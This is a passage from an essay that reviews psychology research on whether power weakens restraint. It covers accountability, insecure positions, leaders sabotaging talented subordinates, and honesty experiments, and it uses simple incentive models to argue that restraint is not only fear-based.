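These findings best fit Guinote's goal account and Pike and Galinsky's point about distractions. They fit badly with the comparison to alcohol, which tends to impair concentration, though Hirsh and colleagues do give alcohol a separate route. But saying the word "red" doesn't tempt people the way a free ticket does. The Stroop results therefore make it unlikely that powerful people have lost the ability to stop themselves, but they don't show whether powerful people use that ability when they would enjoy giving in.

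Better self-control doesn't necessarily make people treat others better. Yin and Smith point out that powerful people give less attention to whatever is irrelevant to their goals, which can include other people. They think this may explain why power can make people worse at reading others. The same focus that helps Dana finish the budget on time may keep Dana from noticing that Omar is upset. Concentration would also help someone plan a fraud.

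### What happens when the brake comes off

In the third experiment by Galinsky and colleagues, recalling power made participants more likely to act in a *social dilemma*, whether acting helped the group or harmed it. A social dilemma is a situation in which what is best for the individual differs from what is good for the group, as when people can add to a shared fund or draw from it. The result is some evidence against the common assumption that morality holds back underlying selfish impulses. If that assumption were right, releasing the brake would nearly always make people behave worse. The usual doubts about recall primes apply, but a selfish impulse by itself can't explain why power also increased helpful action.

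In *On the benign qualities of behavioral disinhibition*, Van den Bos, van Lange and colleagues (2011) studied how people react when they get more than they deserve, a case in which the moral response might be the one they hold back. Suppose Omar's boss praises him warmly in front of the team for a report that a colleague mostly wrote, and gives him a bonus. Omar thinks this is unfair, but everyone expects him to be pleased and objecting would be awkward, so he may not know how to react.

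In eight experiments, some in the laboratory and some outside it, the researchers reminded people of times when they had acted without inhibition. The reminders made people less pleased with what they had unfairly gained, even though the reminders had nothing to do with those gains. So in this case inhibition had been holding back an objection to unfairness, and the reminders weakened that inhibition.

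The effect was strongest in prosocial people, who care about others' outcomes as well as their own, and in people whom the situation had put in a prosocial frame of mind. The researchers did not find it in people with a self-interested outlook. That makes sense if self-interested people had felt no conflict because social pressure and their own wishes both pushed them toward enjoying the bonus. The reminder would then have had no inhibition to reduce.

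These reminders did not manipulate power, since a person can remember dancing on a table without ever having been in charge of anyone. The experiments show what weaker inhibition can do, which is relevant to power only if power weakens inhibition in a similar way. They also mostly concern how people reacted to an unfair gain, and someone who is less pleased with a bonus may still keep it.

Van den Bos, Lind and colleagues (2015), in the later paper *Reminders of behavioral disinhibition increase public conformity in the Asch paradigm*, had people give an answer after hearing others give one that was obviously wrong. The reminders made people more likely to go along with the group in public, though one might expect disinhibited people to speak up for the truth. The researchers argue that the situation is socially threatening and probably activates inhibition, in which case weakening inhibition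 released a wish to belong. They may be right, but disinhibition made people less happy to accept what an authority or coworker was pressing on them in the first set of experiments, and readier to follow the group in the second. It would have been hard to predict both results without knowing in advance which motive was stronger.

Power can also release something closer to anger. In two experiments on sharing a common resource, Wang, Wang and colleagues (*Powerful Individuals Behave Less Cooperatively in Common Resource Dilemmas When Treated Unfairly*) found that high-power participants saw unfair treatment as more unfair than low-power participants did, and cooperated less after it, even with people who had done nothing to them. Sensitivity to unfairness worked more like a virtue in van den Bos and colleagues' experiments, where participants had gained from the unfairness rather than lost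 by it.

*The effects of state power on prosocial behavior* (Zhu, He and Sun, 2024) combined 106 results from 48 papers in which researchers had temporarily made people feel more or less powerful. Across 14,871 participants, power had no significant overall effect on helpful behavior, but the effect depended on whether other people could see. Feeling powerful made people more helpful by 0.75 standard deviations when others could see and less helpful by 0.37 when nobody could, though the second result was just short of significance. Power also made people more helpful by 0.72 standard deviations when an appeal for help mentioned how they would benefit, but had no clear effect (−0.07) when the appeal was about the benefit to others.

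If this pattern is real, it counts against Pike and Galinsky's argument that power makes people less aware of others' thoughts, and so makes negative social consequences seem less serious. People who no longer consider what others think shouldn't become much more generous in front of an audience. A stronger drive for rewards would explain the pattern better, with admiration as the reward.

The pattern may not be real, though. The ten results from public settings come from only four papers, and two of those papers seem to describe the same two experiments, because their group sizes and percentages of women are identical. In the private settings, 5 of the 13 results have a negative estimate but a confidence interval that is mostly or entirely positive, such as −0.74 with an interval from 0.32 to 1.15. In each of these results, the estimate or at least one end of the interval must have the wrong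 sign. If the estimates are wrong, powerful people may not be less helpful in private.

Disinhibition alone therefore implies that people will do more of what they were already inclined to do, but gives little indication of whether that will be bad. The averages in Wei and Jiao's meta-analysis fit this pattern, with power about as strongly linked to useful kinds of approach behavior as to harmful ones. But the harm can still outweigh the benefit, as when a manager makes ten good suggestions and embezzles the pension fund.

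Power does more than bring out a person's character. People's inclinations also depend partly on their situation, and powerful people often have access to other people's money. Sabey advises companies to give power to people who already tend to behave well, or to train people before giving it to them. That is probably good advice, but it has limits, since extra power made even the more honest of Bendahan and colleagues' student leaders more selfish.

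## What happens when the powerful are threatened or held to account?

Organizations can limit the harm that power does by choosing decent managers, and most also monitor the managers they already have. The approach-inhibition theory predicts that power disinhibits people less when they are monitored or when their position is unstable. If good behavior comes mostly from fear, powerful people should behave better under either condition.

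But "threat" covers very different situations. Suppose Dana is about to divide her department's bonus money and would like a large share. She may have to explain the split to her boss, she may lose her bonus if she breaks the rules, or she may worry that the company will give her job to Omar, who has turned out to be very good. Explaining the split would mean an awkward conversation at most, and she can avoid the penalty by following the rules, but Omar could still replace her however fairly she divides the money.

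In their 2008 article, Keltner and colleagues argue that much of the threat to powerful people comes from people with less power. Among humans and other higher primates, weaker individuals can form alliances that cancel out a stronger individual's advantage. Anyone who wants to keep power therefore has to serve other people's interests to some extent. Subordinates also gossip, and they remember who treated them badly. If Dana cheats Omar out of his bonus, he can tell the rest of the department, and they may all refuse to stay late for her.

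This is mainly an argument about who gains and keeps power. It doesn't cover how leaders react when they notice that their subordinates could gang up on them. Dana might treat them better, but she might also try to keep them apart.

### Having to give reasons

In *The Dark Side of Leadership*, a 2009 doctoral thesis, Diana Rus tested whether accountability restrains powerful leaders. Rus knew of no earlier experiment on the question. Each of 82 business students sat alone at a computer, believing they led three subordinates, who didn't actually exist. The team was supposed to rank 12 objects found after a plane crash in the desert, and the leader had to assign the work and send encouraging emails. Some leaders could use their evaluations to fire or reprimand subordinates, while others could only give feedback.

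The leaders then divided 420 points between themselves and their subordinates. Each point they kept was an entry in a lottery for €50 prizes. Before deciding, about half of them read that the experimenter would interview them afterwards about their reasons. The instructions stressed that the experimenter cared about how they reached the decision, not about the split itself.

| What the leader could do | Points kept, no interview expected | Points kept, interview expected |
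|---|---|---|
| Fire or reprimand subordinates | 149 | 121 |
| Give feedback only | 125 | 124 |

An equal share would have been 105 points. Powerful leaders who didn't expect an interview took 44 points more than that, and those who did took only 16 more. Expecting an interview therefore cut the excess by nearly two thirds and eliminated the difference between more and less powerful leaders. The estimate is rough because each group had only about 20 leaders, and the confidence interval for the 28-point drop runs from about 12 to 44 points. Taking more than an equal share isn't necessarily wrong, since, as Rus points out, leaders can reasonably think their role entitles them to something extra.

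This experiment is interesting because the leaders had so little to fear. Nobody had threatened to take their points away, and the experimenter had said that the split didn't matter. The worst that could happen was having to give a feeble reason to somebody's face.

In Rus's explanation, which doesn't depend on fear, people who expect to explain a decision think about it more carefully, consider several points of view and look for objections in advance. On this account, Dana takes less because she has noticed that Omar has a good case for a bigger bonus. But the numbers would look the same if she were only trying to avoid embarrassment. A study could separate these explanations by asking some leaders to write down their reasons and then destroy the paper unread. If they also took less, careful thought would probably explain more of the effect than embarrassment does.

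Rus also surveyed 166 managers and supervisors in the United Kingdom. They rated their sense of power, how far they had to answer for what they did at work, and how often in the past year they had behaved in self-serving ways, such as blaming a subordinate for their own mistake. Overall, sense of power had almost no correlation with self-serving behavior (0.02). But Rus's estimates imply that a one-point higher sense of power went with about 0.2 points more self-serving behavior among managers who felt less accountable than most, and about 0.2 points less among those who felt unusually accountable, on five-point scales.

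The managers reported their own misconduct, and people who feel watched may be less willing to admit to it. But this would explain the result only if it applied mainly to managers who felt powerful. The survey also found that managers who felt more powerful felt more accountable, with a correlation of 0.44. This fits poorly with the approach-inhibition theory, which says that power brings freedom from constraint. Power without accountability is easy to create in a laboratory but may be less typical of offices.

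The later journal article, *Leader power and self-serving behavior* (Rus, van Knippenberg and van Knippenberg, 2012), concludes that accountability could be a powerful tool against self-serving leaders. In the thesis, Rus is more cautious and warns that the kind of accountability matters. Under *process accountability*, people have to justify how they made a decision, while under *outcome accountability* they are judged only on the result. Rus cites research in which pure outcome accountability made people more political, worse at reaching compromises and more likely to keep investing in a failing plan. A manager judged only on the team's output might meet the target in ways that make the team miserable.

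Three studies found something similar for *moral hazard*, where one person takes a risk and someone else bears the losses, as when a fund manager gambles with clients' savings. Power made people more self-serving, but having to justify how they made their decisions reduced self-serving choices and weakened the effect of power. If only fear of consequences mattered, having to answer for results should restrain people at least as well, because fund managers are usually fired for bad results. But a manager who answers only for returns has no reason to stop gambling while the gambles are paying off.

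Two older findings that Rus cites also suggest that being answerable and being afraid are different. Philip Tetlock found that US presidents expressed more complex thinking after their election, when they had to justify themselves to many different groups, than before it. Candidates are hardly free from threat, since the voters can end their hopes of power altogether, yet it was the presidents who weighed more points of view. (Tetlock studied what presidents said in public, so their private thinking may have changed less.)

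David Winter and Nicole Barenbaum found that people with a strong need for power tended toward gambling and other self-indulgence, but acted responsibly if they had younger siblings or had become parents. Rus counts this as an effect of accountability. But a baby can't demand reasons for a decision or punish anyone for it. These people may have cared about someone who depended on them, which would make their restraint value-based.

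### Power that people haven't earned

Undeserved power might also feel threatening, because other people have grounds to challenge it. In four experiments with Dutch and American students, researchers tested whether it matters if power is deserved. In one, 104 women took what they thought was a test of leadership ability. Some heard that they had done well and would therefore be the manager. Others heard that they would be the manager despite doing badly, because the researchers wanted a man in the other role. The rest heard that they would be employees, either because they had done badly or despite having done well. Everyone then chose between a safe and a risky plan for saving jobs at a car manufacturer.

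When the test results determined the roles, managers tended to choose the risky plan more often than employees did. When the roles were unfair, the difference disappeared. But the evidence is weak, since the difference under fair roles wasn't quite significant (p = .09) and the overall pattern barely was (p = .049). Unfairness also had little effect on the managers' choices, but it seemed to make the employees bolder. Across all four experiments, undeserved power did make people less inclined toward approach, so the other results support the idea somewhat better than this one does.

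It's hard to say what this implies about fear. A manager who got the job unfairly may hold back because she expects trouble from the employees, or because she feels bad about giving them orders. The researchers mention both possibilities. Guilt fits the hypocrisy experiments a little better, because nobody could challenge the students who recalled undeserved power, but fear fits the cookie experiment better. The four experiments measured motivation, willingness to haggle over a car and willingness to take risks, not whether anyone behaved badly.

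### When a position is insecure

The best support for the idea that threat restrains powerful people comes from another set of four studies, which compared secure power with power that people might lose. Powerful people behaved less ethically than powerless people only when their power was secure. The researchers' explanation is that cheating is risky, and people with secure power are more willing to take risks.

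That explanation requires insecure power to make people more cautious, and psychologists disagree about whether it does. *Dominance and Prestige* (Maner and Case, 2016) describes two experiments that Jon Maner and colleagues published in 2007. In one, participants had earned $5 and could bet any part of it on how well they would do on a mental task. They got three times their bet if they did well and lost it otherwise, so betting made money on average for anyone with a better than one-in-three chance of success. Putting people in charge of a group made most of them bet more, but those who said they strongly wanted authority or admiration bet less.

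In the other experiment, the researchers told some leaders that they could lose their position and others that they couldn't. Everyone then pumped up a simulated balloon, a standard test of risk-taking. Each pump earns money, but if the balloon bursts, the money is gone. Leaders who couldn't lose their position took more risks, whatever their motives. When the position was insecure, the leaders who cared most about rank became especially careful.

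*Something to lose and nothing to gain* (Jordan, Sivanathan and Galinsky, 2011) found almost the reverse. In its studies, people took the most risks when they had power they might lose or lacked power and couldn't gain it. *Power and Risk* (Jordan, 2012) attributes this to stress. Participants in those two positions had faster heart rates, and inducing stress alone also led people to take more risks. Jordan compares this to Robert Sapolsky's research on other primates. The animals at the top start fewer fights than those below them when the hierarchy is stable, but more when it's unstable, because they have a position to defend.

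These results conflict with Maner's and with the basic prediction that power increases risk-taking. That prediction should hold best when power is secure, but it fails there if people with secure power take fewer risks than people who are securely powerless. Galinsky co-authored both this research and the studies that found that power makes people optimistic about risk.

The results may differ because some gambles affect a leader's position and others don't. If burst balloons might count against leaders when roles are reassigned, caution helps them keep the job. A hand of blackjack may not affect their position, so only stress would influence how they play. The studies may also have had different mixes of participants, since Maner and colleagues found caution only in people who cared about rank. Neither explanation has much direct evidence.

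Apart from any stress it causes, insecurity can also weaken the threat of punishment, because people who expect to lose their jobs anyway have less to lose by getting caught. Suppose a supplier offers Dana a $5,000 kickback. Keeping her job is worth $100,000 to her, and if she takes the money, there's a 10% chance that the company will find out and fire her. If her job is otherwise safe, the expected cost is $10,000, which is more than the kickback. Now suppose she thinks there's an 80% chance that a reorganization will eliminate her job anyway. She has only a 20% chance of still having a job to lose, so the expected cost falls to $2,000. Taking the kickback now leaves her better off, even though the penalty and the odds of getting caught haven't changed.

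### Leaders who turn on their own group

In *The essential tension between leadership and power*, Maner and Mead (2010) report five experiments in which leaders could either help their group succeed or protect their own position. Most chose to help the group. The exceptions were leaders who both strongly desired authority and might lose their position.

In the experiments Maner and Case describe, leaders in the insecure condition heard that the roles might change depending on how everyone performed, but not how or by whom this would be decided. Everyone also heard, as if in passing, that one member of the group was especially good at the task. In one experiment the group had to build a puzzle, and the leader decided who would direct the work, who would build and who would hold the stopwatch. Insecure leaders who liked authority tended to give the stopwatch to the most skilled member.

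In another experiment, researchers told leaders that too many people had turned up and let them suggest whom to send home. One group member was very good at the task and another was quite bad at it. The same kind of leader preferred to send the good one home. In a third experiment, these leaders kept most of the useful clues to themselves instead of sharing them with the group.

Maner and his colleagues went on to find several other tactics:

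- Leaders limited how many messages a talented subordinate could exchange with the others, or put that person in a room alone, though they knew that the group would do better working together.
- They paired a talented subordinate with someone whose personality was supposedly a bad match, so that the two were unlikely to become friends.
- They gave a difficult math task to a gifted student who was majoring in English literature and creative writing. In a follow-up, leaders made the same kind of mismatch after the experimenters had told them outright that people do best in roles that suit their skills.
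- They placed their own chair about 5 inches from a talented subordinate's, compared with about 25 inches in groups without a leader. The more they worried that the subordinate would outperform them, the closer they sat.

It is difficult to find an innocent reason for giving the math problems to the English major. Sitting close to someone is hardly misconduct, and a worried leader might do it in the hope of learning something.

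Leaders who wanted admiration more than authority instead gave talented people important roles and encouraged them to mix with the rest of the group, even when their own position was at risk. Both kinds of leader faced the same threat, but a leader who wants to give orders sees a brilliant subordinate as a rival, while one who wants respect can get it by leading a team that does well.

These findings complicate the argument by Keltner and colleagues that subordinates' alliances keep leaders in check. Both articles draw on Frans de Waal's work on chimpanzees. Keltner and colleagues emphasize that powerful chimpanzees stay in power by settling conflicts and sharing resources fairly. Maner and Case emphasize that an alpha male who sees two potential rivals grooming each other may charge at them to drive them apart. A leader who fears an alliance can respond in either way, by trying to deserve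 the group's support or by preventing the alliance from forming.

All the sabotage experiments come from one group of researchers, and the pattern depends on a combination of the leader's motives, the security of the position and the subordinate's talent. Complicated patterns like this often fail to replicate, so a replication by another laboratory would be useful. But the pattern appeared in experiments with many different measures, which is more reassuring than a single striking result.

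A leader can also feel threatened without being in any danger of losing the job. Fast and Chen (2009), in *When the Boss Feels Inadequate*, report four studies in which powerful people became aggressive if they felt incompetent in the area where they held power. This was true whether the researchers measured people's power at work, had them recall a powerful role or gave them one in the laboratory. When the researchers boosted people's sense of self-worth, the aggression disappeared.

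So the threat here was to the person's self-image. If Dana can't follow the new accounting system and suspects everybody has noticed, she may snap at Omar when he offers to explain it, even if her job is safe. If Fast and Chen are right, a warning about her behavior could easily make her feel more inadequate, and therefore more hostile. Telling her she is good at other parts of the job might do more to protect Omar.

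Personality also affects how people respond. Williams's (2014) *Serving the Self From the Seat of Power* reviews research from several fields on why some leaders serve themselves and others serve their group. Williams argues that power makes people pursue their goals harder, so it leads to selfish behavior in people whose goals are selfish. According to Goizueta Business School's summary, *Understanding self-serving behavior in leaders*, the review found that such people tend to feel less guilt and to be more narcissistic, less honest and less agreeable than others. It also found that threats to leaders' power made their behavior worse, especially if they were already prone to serve themselves.

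This weakens the case for controlling ruthless leaders by keeping them nervous. People who feel little guilt most need external restraint, since their consciences won't restrain them, but they also seem the most likely to respond to a threat by attacking whoever might replace them.

### What the leader can do about the threat

Many of these results fit together if we ask how misconduct would change the leader's chances of keeping power. Let g be what a leader gains directly from some harmful act, and let V be the value of the leader's position. Let d be the amount by which the act raises the chance of losing that position. A leader who cares only about these things will do it if

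g > d·V

If an auditor is likely to discover the act, committing it raises the leader's chance of losing the position, which gives the leader a reason to hold back. That reason is stronger when the position is more valuable. If a reorganization will probably abolish the job whatever the leader does, the act barely changes the chance of losing it, so the threat provides little restraint.

When the danger comes from a talented subordinate, sabotage *lowers* the chance of losing the position, so d is negative. Suppose Omar has a 30% chance of replacing Dana, and she can reduce it to 10% by giving him a task he is bound to do badly. If her job is worth $100,000 to her, sabotaging Omar is worth $20,000, even though she gains nothing from it directly. The more the job is worth to her, the stronger her incentive to sabotage him.

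Maner and Mead's insecure leaders had heard that performance might determine who kept the leading role, and they had no reason to think that treating people well would protect them. If the experimenters had said that the group would vote on whether to keep the leader, the same fear of losing the role might have produced much better behavior. An experiment comparing these two kinds of insecurity would be very useful, because "unstable power" could mean either.

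Maner and Mead's finding that the selfish behavior disappeared when the group competed against a rival group also fits. The rival is a threat, but one that a leader can't reduce by demoting the group's most capable member. Competition may also have made the leaders identify more with their own group, which would have changed their motives as well as their incentives.

The formula doesn't cover Fast and Chen's aggressive bosses, who weren't obviously protecting a position, or the stress that Jordan describes. It also doesn't easily explain Rus's accountable leaders. They expected no penalty, so d was about zero and they should have taken as many points as everyone else, but they took fewer. One could account for embarrassment by subtracting it from g, but if the leaders took fewer points because they had thought harder about what was fair, adjusting the incentives wouldn't describe what happened.

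A threat is therefore most likely to restrain people when it comes only if they do harm and they can still keep something by behaving well. It's most likely to provoke them when they can escape it by hurting someone else, or when it makes them feel incompetent. If the company wants Dana to treat Omar fairly, asking her to explain how she divided the bonuses should work better than hinting that he might get her job.

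The idea that people behave well only under threat is hardest to reconcile with Maner and Mead's experiments, in which even leaders who loved giving orders put the group first once they knew that nobody could replace them. But these leaders had no reason to do otherwise, because a talented subordinate only made their group more successful. The Swiss business students who led groups were also safe from their followers, and many of them took their followers' money when they could. Security removes leaders' reason to attack rivals, but they may still want their followers' money.

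## Does it follow that people restrain themselves only out of fear?

The argument that people behave well only under threat has two premises, that power makes people feel less threatened and that people with power restrain themselves less. The conclusion is that threat must have restrained them before they had power, and that it restrains everybody else too.

Both premises are partly true, but the conclusion doesn't follow. Power might weaken restraint other than by reducing threat, for instance by making a prize more tempting. And people who lose some of their restraint when the threat is gone may keep the rest.

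### How good are the premises?

Some of the evidence that power reduces threat is physical. *Understanding Police Performance Under Stress* describes experiments in which people recalled having power or got extra leverage in a negotiation. Their heart and blood vessel responses became more like those of someone who feels equal to a task and less like those of someone who feels overwhelmed. But people with high status showed more of this second, threatened pattern if the hierarchy seemed unstable or illegitimate. Power also gives people something new to worry about, since *Reaching the top but not feeling on top of the world* adds that powerful people are generally very alert to anything that could cost them their power.

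This isn't quite the right kind of threat for the argument, either. A negotiator whose heartbeat indicates confidence probably expects the negotiation to go well, but we can't infer much from that about whether they expect to get away with lying. Anderson and Galinsky's finding that power makes dangers seem less likely is closer to the right kind of evidence.

The second premise has a different problem. Powerful people do behave somewhat worse on average, but *Cheating at the Top* (Kim and Guinote, 2021) suggests that this is largely because of who gets power. The researchers measured *dominance*, a tendency to be forceful and get one's own way, and found that dominant people were more likely both to have powerful jobs and to cheat. In one study, 179 employees threw a virtual die five times and reported the total, which had to be 14 or more to get them into a second, better-paid study. The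 researchers had programmed the die to add up to 12, so anyone who reported 14 was lying, and 63 people did.

Employees with power lied more often, but the link was no longer statistically significant once Kim and Guinote took dominance into account. The same happened when they asked members of local Facebook groups how far they had broken Covid lockdown rules. However, the estimate for power fell only from 0.36 to 0.30 in the die study and from 0.121 to 0.103 in the lockdown survey, so about five sixths of the link remained in each. Dominance probably explains part of why powerful people cheat more, but these figures don't show that it explains most of it.

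### Ann, Ben and Cal

Suppose both premises were completely true. A simple model shows why the conclusion still wouldn't follow. Someone does a harmful act if

w × g > p × F + m

Here g is what they gain and w is the weight they give to rewards. On the other side, p is how likely they think punishment is, F is how bad it would be for them, and m is their own objection to the act. Let g be 10, w be 1 and F be 16.

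Ann objects a little to the act (m = 4), while Ben and Cal object a lot (m = 11). Ann and Ben think the chance of punishment (p) is 50% before they gain power and 5% afterwards. Cal has never faced punishment for this act, so p is always 0, but power makes Cal keener on rewards and raises w to 1.5.

| Person | Before gaining power | After gaining power |
|---|---|---|
| Ann | 10 against 12, refrains | 10 against 4.8, acts |
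| Ben | 10 against 19, refrains | 10 against 11.8, refrains |
| Cal | 10 against 11, refrains | 15 against 11, acts |

Only Ann was held back by threat, but anyone watching her and Cal would see the same thing, a decent person who gained power and started doing harm. Researchers who studied a hundred people like Cal would find that power reduces restraint, but they'd be wrong to conclude that the restraint had come from fear.

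Even Ann doesn't hold back only out of fear. Before she has power, the expected punishment is 8 and she stands to gain 10, so the threat alone wouldn't stop her. She holds back because she also objects to the act, and she would go ahead if either the threat or the objection were removed. This probably describes a lot of ordinary good behavior. For example, someone who mildly disapproves of fiddling expenses and also thinks the accounts department might notice can refrain without working out which of the two is stopping them.

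Ben's restraint is also less secure than it looks. If power also made him keener on rewards, raising w to 1.5, the reward would weigh 15 against a deterrent of 11.8, and he would act. With the earlier 50% chance of punishment, the deterrent would be 19 and he would still refrain. So a threat can make no difference to someone for years and then start to matter when the temptation grows.

Power could also weaken the objection. If m fell from 11 to 9, Cal would act without any extra appetite for rewards, and this is roughly what Bendahan and colleagues assume happened to their student leaders. The model also assumes that a big enough reward can outweigh any objection, but some people don't seem to treat certain acts that way. They wouldn't betray a friend for a reward of 10 or 10,000, so for them m doesn't really belong in a sum.

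Ann's restraint is mostly threat-based, meaning she would lose it if the threat went away. Ben's and Cal's is value-based. To find out which kind someone has, we need to know what they would do if p were zero and nothing else changed.

### Holding back with nothing to fear

In the revised version of Gray's theory, a conflict between motives is enough to activate the inhibition system, even when it involves no danger. The approach-inhibition theory relies on the older version, so its readers could easily assume that anyone who holds back is afraid.

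Suppose Dana could read Omar's private messages, without anyone ever knowing, to find out whether he is applying for other jobs. She badly wants to look, but she also thinks it would be a rotten thing to do. According to the older theory, her inhibition system should not activate, because she faces no punishment. In the revised theory, the conflict between wanting to look and objecting to it could be enough to make her stop. The experiments by van den Bos and colleagues on undeserved rewards are also based on the idea that personal values can be one side of such a conflict.

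After stopping to think, Dana may still decide to read the messages. Other people would never consider reading them, so they have no conflict and nothing to inhibit. They show perfect restraint while their inhibition system is inactive, so measuring how inhibited people are doesn't measure how well they behave.

One could reply that Dana is afraid of feeling guilty. But if guilt counts as a threat, so does every other bad feeling about doing wrong, and "people restrain themselves only out of fear" becomes true whatever they do. It also stops being much of a worry about power, because a promotion that may protect Dana from the personnel department doesn't automatically protect her from her own conscience.

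### What people do when nobody can find out

Plato's *Republic* contains the best-known early version of this question. Glaucon tells of a shepherd who finds a ring that makes him invisible, and uses it to seduce the queen, kill the king and take the throne. Glaucon argues that a just man with such a ring would behave exactly like an unjust one. He says people agree to be just because they fear suffering injustice more than they enjoy committing it, and that anyone strong enough to do without this agreement would be mad to accept it. He makes this argument because he wants Socrates to show him what is wrong with it, not because he believes it.

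Plato's own answer, as Case (2022) explains in *Why be Moral?*, is that you should do what's right even if you could never be punished. This is a claim about what people have reason to do, whereas Glaucon's is about what they would actually do. Researchers can test a modest version of Glaucon's claim with a die and a cup.

In some experiments, people privately roll a die or toss a coin and report the result, earning more for some results than for others, as in the dice game from the hypocrisy experiments. Because the results are private, researchers can detect lying only across a whole group. *Preferences for Truth-telling* (Abeler, Nosenzo and Raymond, 2016) combined 90 such studies, with 44,390 participants in 47 countries. In a typical game with a top prize of $1, honest people would average about 50 cents, and people who cared only about money would all claim the dollar. The actual average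 was about 62 cents, so people gave up roughly three quarters of what they could have gained by lying.

Participants didn't lie noticeably more when the stakes rose, though the most anyone could gain was about $50. Those who reported repeatedly claimed less with practice, if anything, so they weren't simply slow to realize that they could cheat.

Glaucon's prediction is therefore wrong about most of these people, but they may not have been honest for honesty's sake. Abeler and colleagues ran new experiments to find out. In one, students drew a chip worth £4 or £10 and reported which it was. When only 10% of the chips were worth £10, about 39% of the students who drew £4 claimed to have drawn £10. The share was about 67% when 60% of the chips were worth £10. No one could prove a lie in either group, but claiming £10 looks less suspicious when more people really have drawn it.

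In another experiment, students drew a number from 1 to 10 and were due that many pounds. A computer recorded the draw for some of them. These students sat wherever they liked, took their own coins from an envelope and left without meeting the experimenter, who could later see that someone at a certain desk had lied but not who. They lied less than students whose draws nobody could see. They had no punishment to fear, but they apparently disliked a stranger knowing that somebody had cheated, even if the stranger couldn't tell it was them.

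Abeler and colleagues conclude that people want both to be honest and to look honest. They show how the two motives could combine in a game that pays from 1 to 6. In their example, lying always costs the liar 3, whoever is watching. Looking suspicious adds a second cost, equal to the person's concern for reputation multiplied by the share of liars among people who report the same number. Suppose someone rolls a two and has a concern for reputation of 6, which is average. About 37% of the people who claim a six are lying, so claiming a six would add about 2.2, for a total cost of 5.2 against a gain of 4. Only about 15% of the people who claim a five are lying, but claiming a five would still cost 3.9 for a gain of 3. This person therefore tells the truth, though neither motive would be enough alone.

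The researchers chose these numbers to fit the data, and other combinations might fit about as well. But a model with only the concern for reputation predicted a pattern far from the actual reports. The cost of 3 plays the same role as m does for Ann, Ben and Cal, and the data are hard to explain without it.

Averages from cheating games deserve some suspicion. *Meaningless Means #3* (Joe, Leif and Uri, 2023) examined a different meta-analysis, which had put the share of liars at 30% in coin-flip games and 52% in die-roll games. One paper, in which people could lie to win a Lindt chocolate, counted as 48 of the 163 coin-flip results. Counting it once would have raised the average from 30% to 35%. Another result came from 12 Franciscan nuns, none of whom appeared to lie for money. Nuns, students and people who may not want the chocolate have no meaningful average rate of lying. Even without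 an exact rate, it is clear that a large share of people pass up money they could take without any risk.

Researchers can also change how much people cheat without changing their risk of being caught. In *Commitment to honesty oaths decreases dishonesty* (2023), participants picked one of six shapes, either in their heads or by writing it down in private, and then saw how much each shape was worth. They could claim to have picked the most valuable one, and nobody could check. An oath to be honest still reduced cheating. In *Beyond attention*, methylphenidate (Ritalin) made healthy adults more honest about die rolls they made under a cup in an empty room. *Cost-free charity facilitates dishonesty in a dice-rolling experiment* found that people cheated more when charity cost them nothing.

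If people were honest only because they feared punishment, none of these should have worked. They also show that value-based restraint can weaken while the threat stays the same, as it would if power reduced Cal's objection from 11 to 9.

Generosity is another test. In a *dictator game*, one person receives some money and decides how much to give to another, who has no say, so keeping it all is usually safe. According to figures that Abeler and colleagues cite, people give away 28 cents of each dollar on average. But an experimenter may be able to see what they give, so some of this generosity could be for show.

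Bradley, Lawrence and Ferguson (2018), in *Does observability affect prosociality?*, combined 134 results on whether people are kinder when others can observe them. They are, but the correlation was only 0.141. It was 0.248 when the choice could affect how others treated the person later in the experiment, and 0.119 when it couldn't. So expecting a response increases the effect, but being observed has some effect without it. These correlations measure the effect of an audience relative to the ordinary differences between people, not how kind people would be in complete secrecy. An audience could have the same small effect whether people give a lot or a little when unobserved.

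A diplomatic license plate may be the nearest thing to a real ring of Gyges. According to NBER's *Why Some Diplomats Park Illegally*, about 1,700 consular staff from 146 countries, and their families, could ignore New York parking fines until November 2002. In *Cultures of Corruption*, Raymond Fisman and Edward Miguel used this immunity to study how officials behave with practically no legal enforcement. Diplomats from more corrupt countries ran up many more unpaid tickets. Everybody had the same immunity, so the difference had to come from something the diplomats brought with them, such as their own standards or what their superiors at home would tolerate.

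### The best case for fear

The parking tickets also provide some of the best evidence on the other side. When the city gained the right to confiscate diplomats' plates, unpaid violations dropped sharply. Evidently, many diplomats had been like Ann, whose objection was too weak to stop her without a penalty. Parking in front of a fire hydrant to get to a meeting is also a choice people make in everyday life, unlike rolling a die under a cup.

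A defender of the fear account can also argue that people in laboratories never quite believe they're alone, because all their lives other people have noticed what they do and treated them accordingly. A student in a cubicle may know that the experimenter can't see the die and still behave as if somebody could, just as people lower their voices in an empty church. On this view, wanting to look honest is an old fear of punishment that persists when there is nothing to fear.

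If people restrained themselves only out of fear, we might expect small reminders of being watched to make them behave better. Some researchers had reported that pictures of eyes do this, but Rotella, Sparks and colleagues (2021), in *No effect of ‘watching eyes’*, tried to replicate the effect and didn't find it. That counts slightly against the idea but doesn't rule it out, because people who always feel watched wouldn't need a picture to remind them.

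A more serious version of the argument concerns how people acquire values. Ben may object so strongly because his parents, teachers and employers punished him whenever he did something similar, and his objection might fade if nobody punished him again. Suppose it shrinks by 5% a year after he gains power. In the third year, his objection and the small remaining threat still add up to 10.2, which is enough to stop him. In the fourth year they add up to 9.8, and he acts. Researchers who observed Ben for only an hour before then would have missed the decline and concluded that he restrained himself on principle.

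This may well be true of some people, and none of the cheating games can exclude it, because none of them lasts long enough. But the claim covers both where restraint comes from and what maintains it, and these can differ. Someone may have learned to read because a strict teacher frightened them, and still read novels at sixty for pleasure. To show that Ben's values still depend on threat, researchers would have to follow people for years after they gained secure power and see whether their objections weakened. They would also need a comparison group, since people's values change for many reasons as they get older.

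The evidence contradicts the claim that people restrain themselves only out of fear. Fear is clearly one reason, though, and it may be a major one for some people and some kinds of wrongdoing.

### An experiment that could separate them

According to the fear account, power weakens restraint because it makes punishment seem less likely. If so, power should make no difference when everyone already knows that punishment is impossible.

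To test this, researchers could randomly give people high power, low power or neither, and then let them take money from another participant by lying in the game with the shapes. Half of each group would keep their choice of shape in their heads. The other half would first enter it on a computer, knowing that the researchers would check some of the records and take away the earnings of anyone who had lied. The prize and the harm to the victim would have to be the same for everyone, unlike in the experiment with the Swiss students.

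| What power changes | Effect of power when liars may lose their earnings | Effect of power when nobody can check |
|---|---|---|
| Punishment seems less likely | More lying | No difference |
| Rewards matter more | More lying | More lying |
| The person objects less | More lying | More lying |

Offering the same money for a harmless task would help to distinguish between the last two rows. Powerful people should also work harder at something dull, like counting zeros on a page, if power makes rewards matter more to them, but not if it only weakens their objection to cheating.

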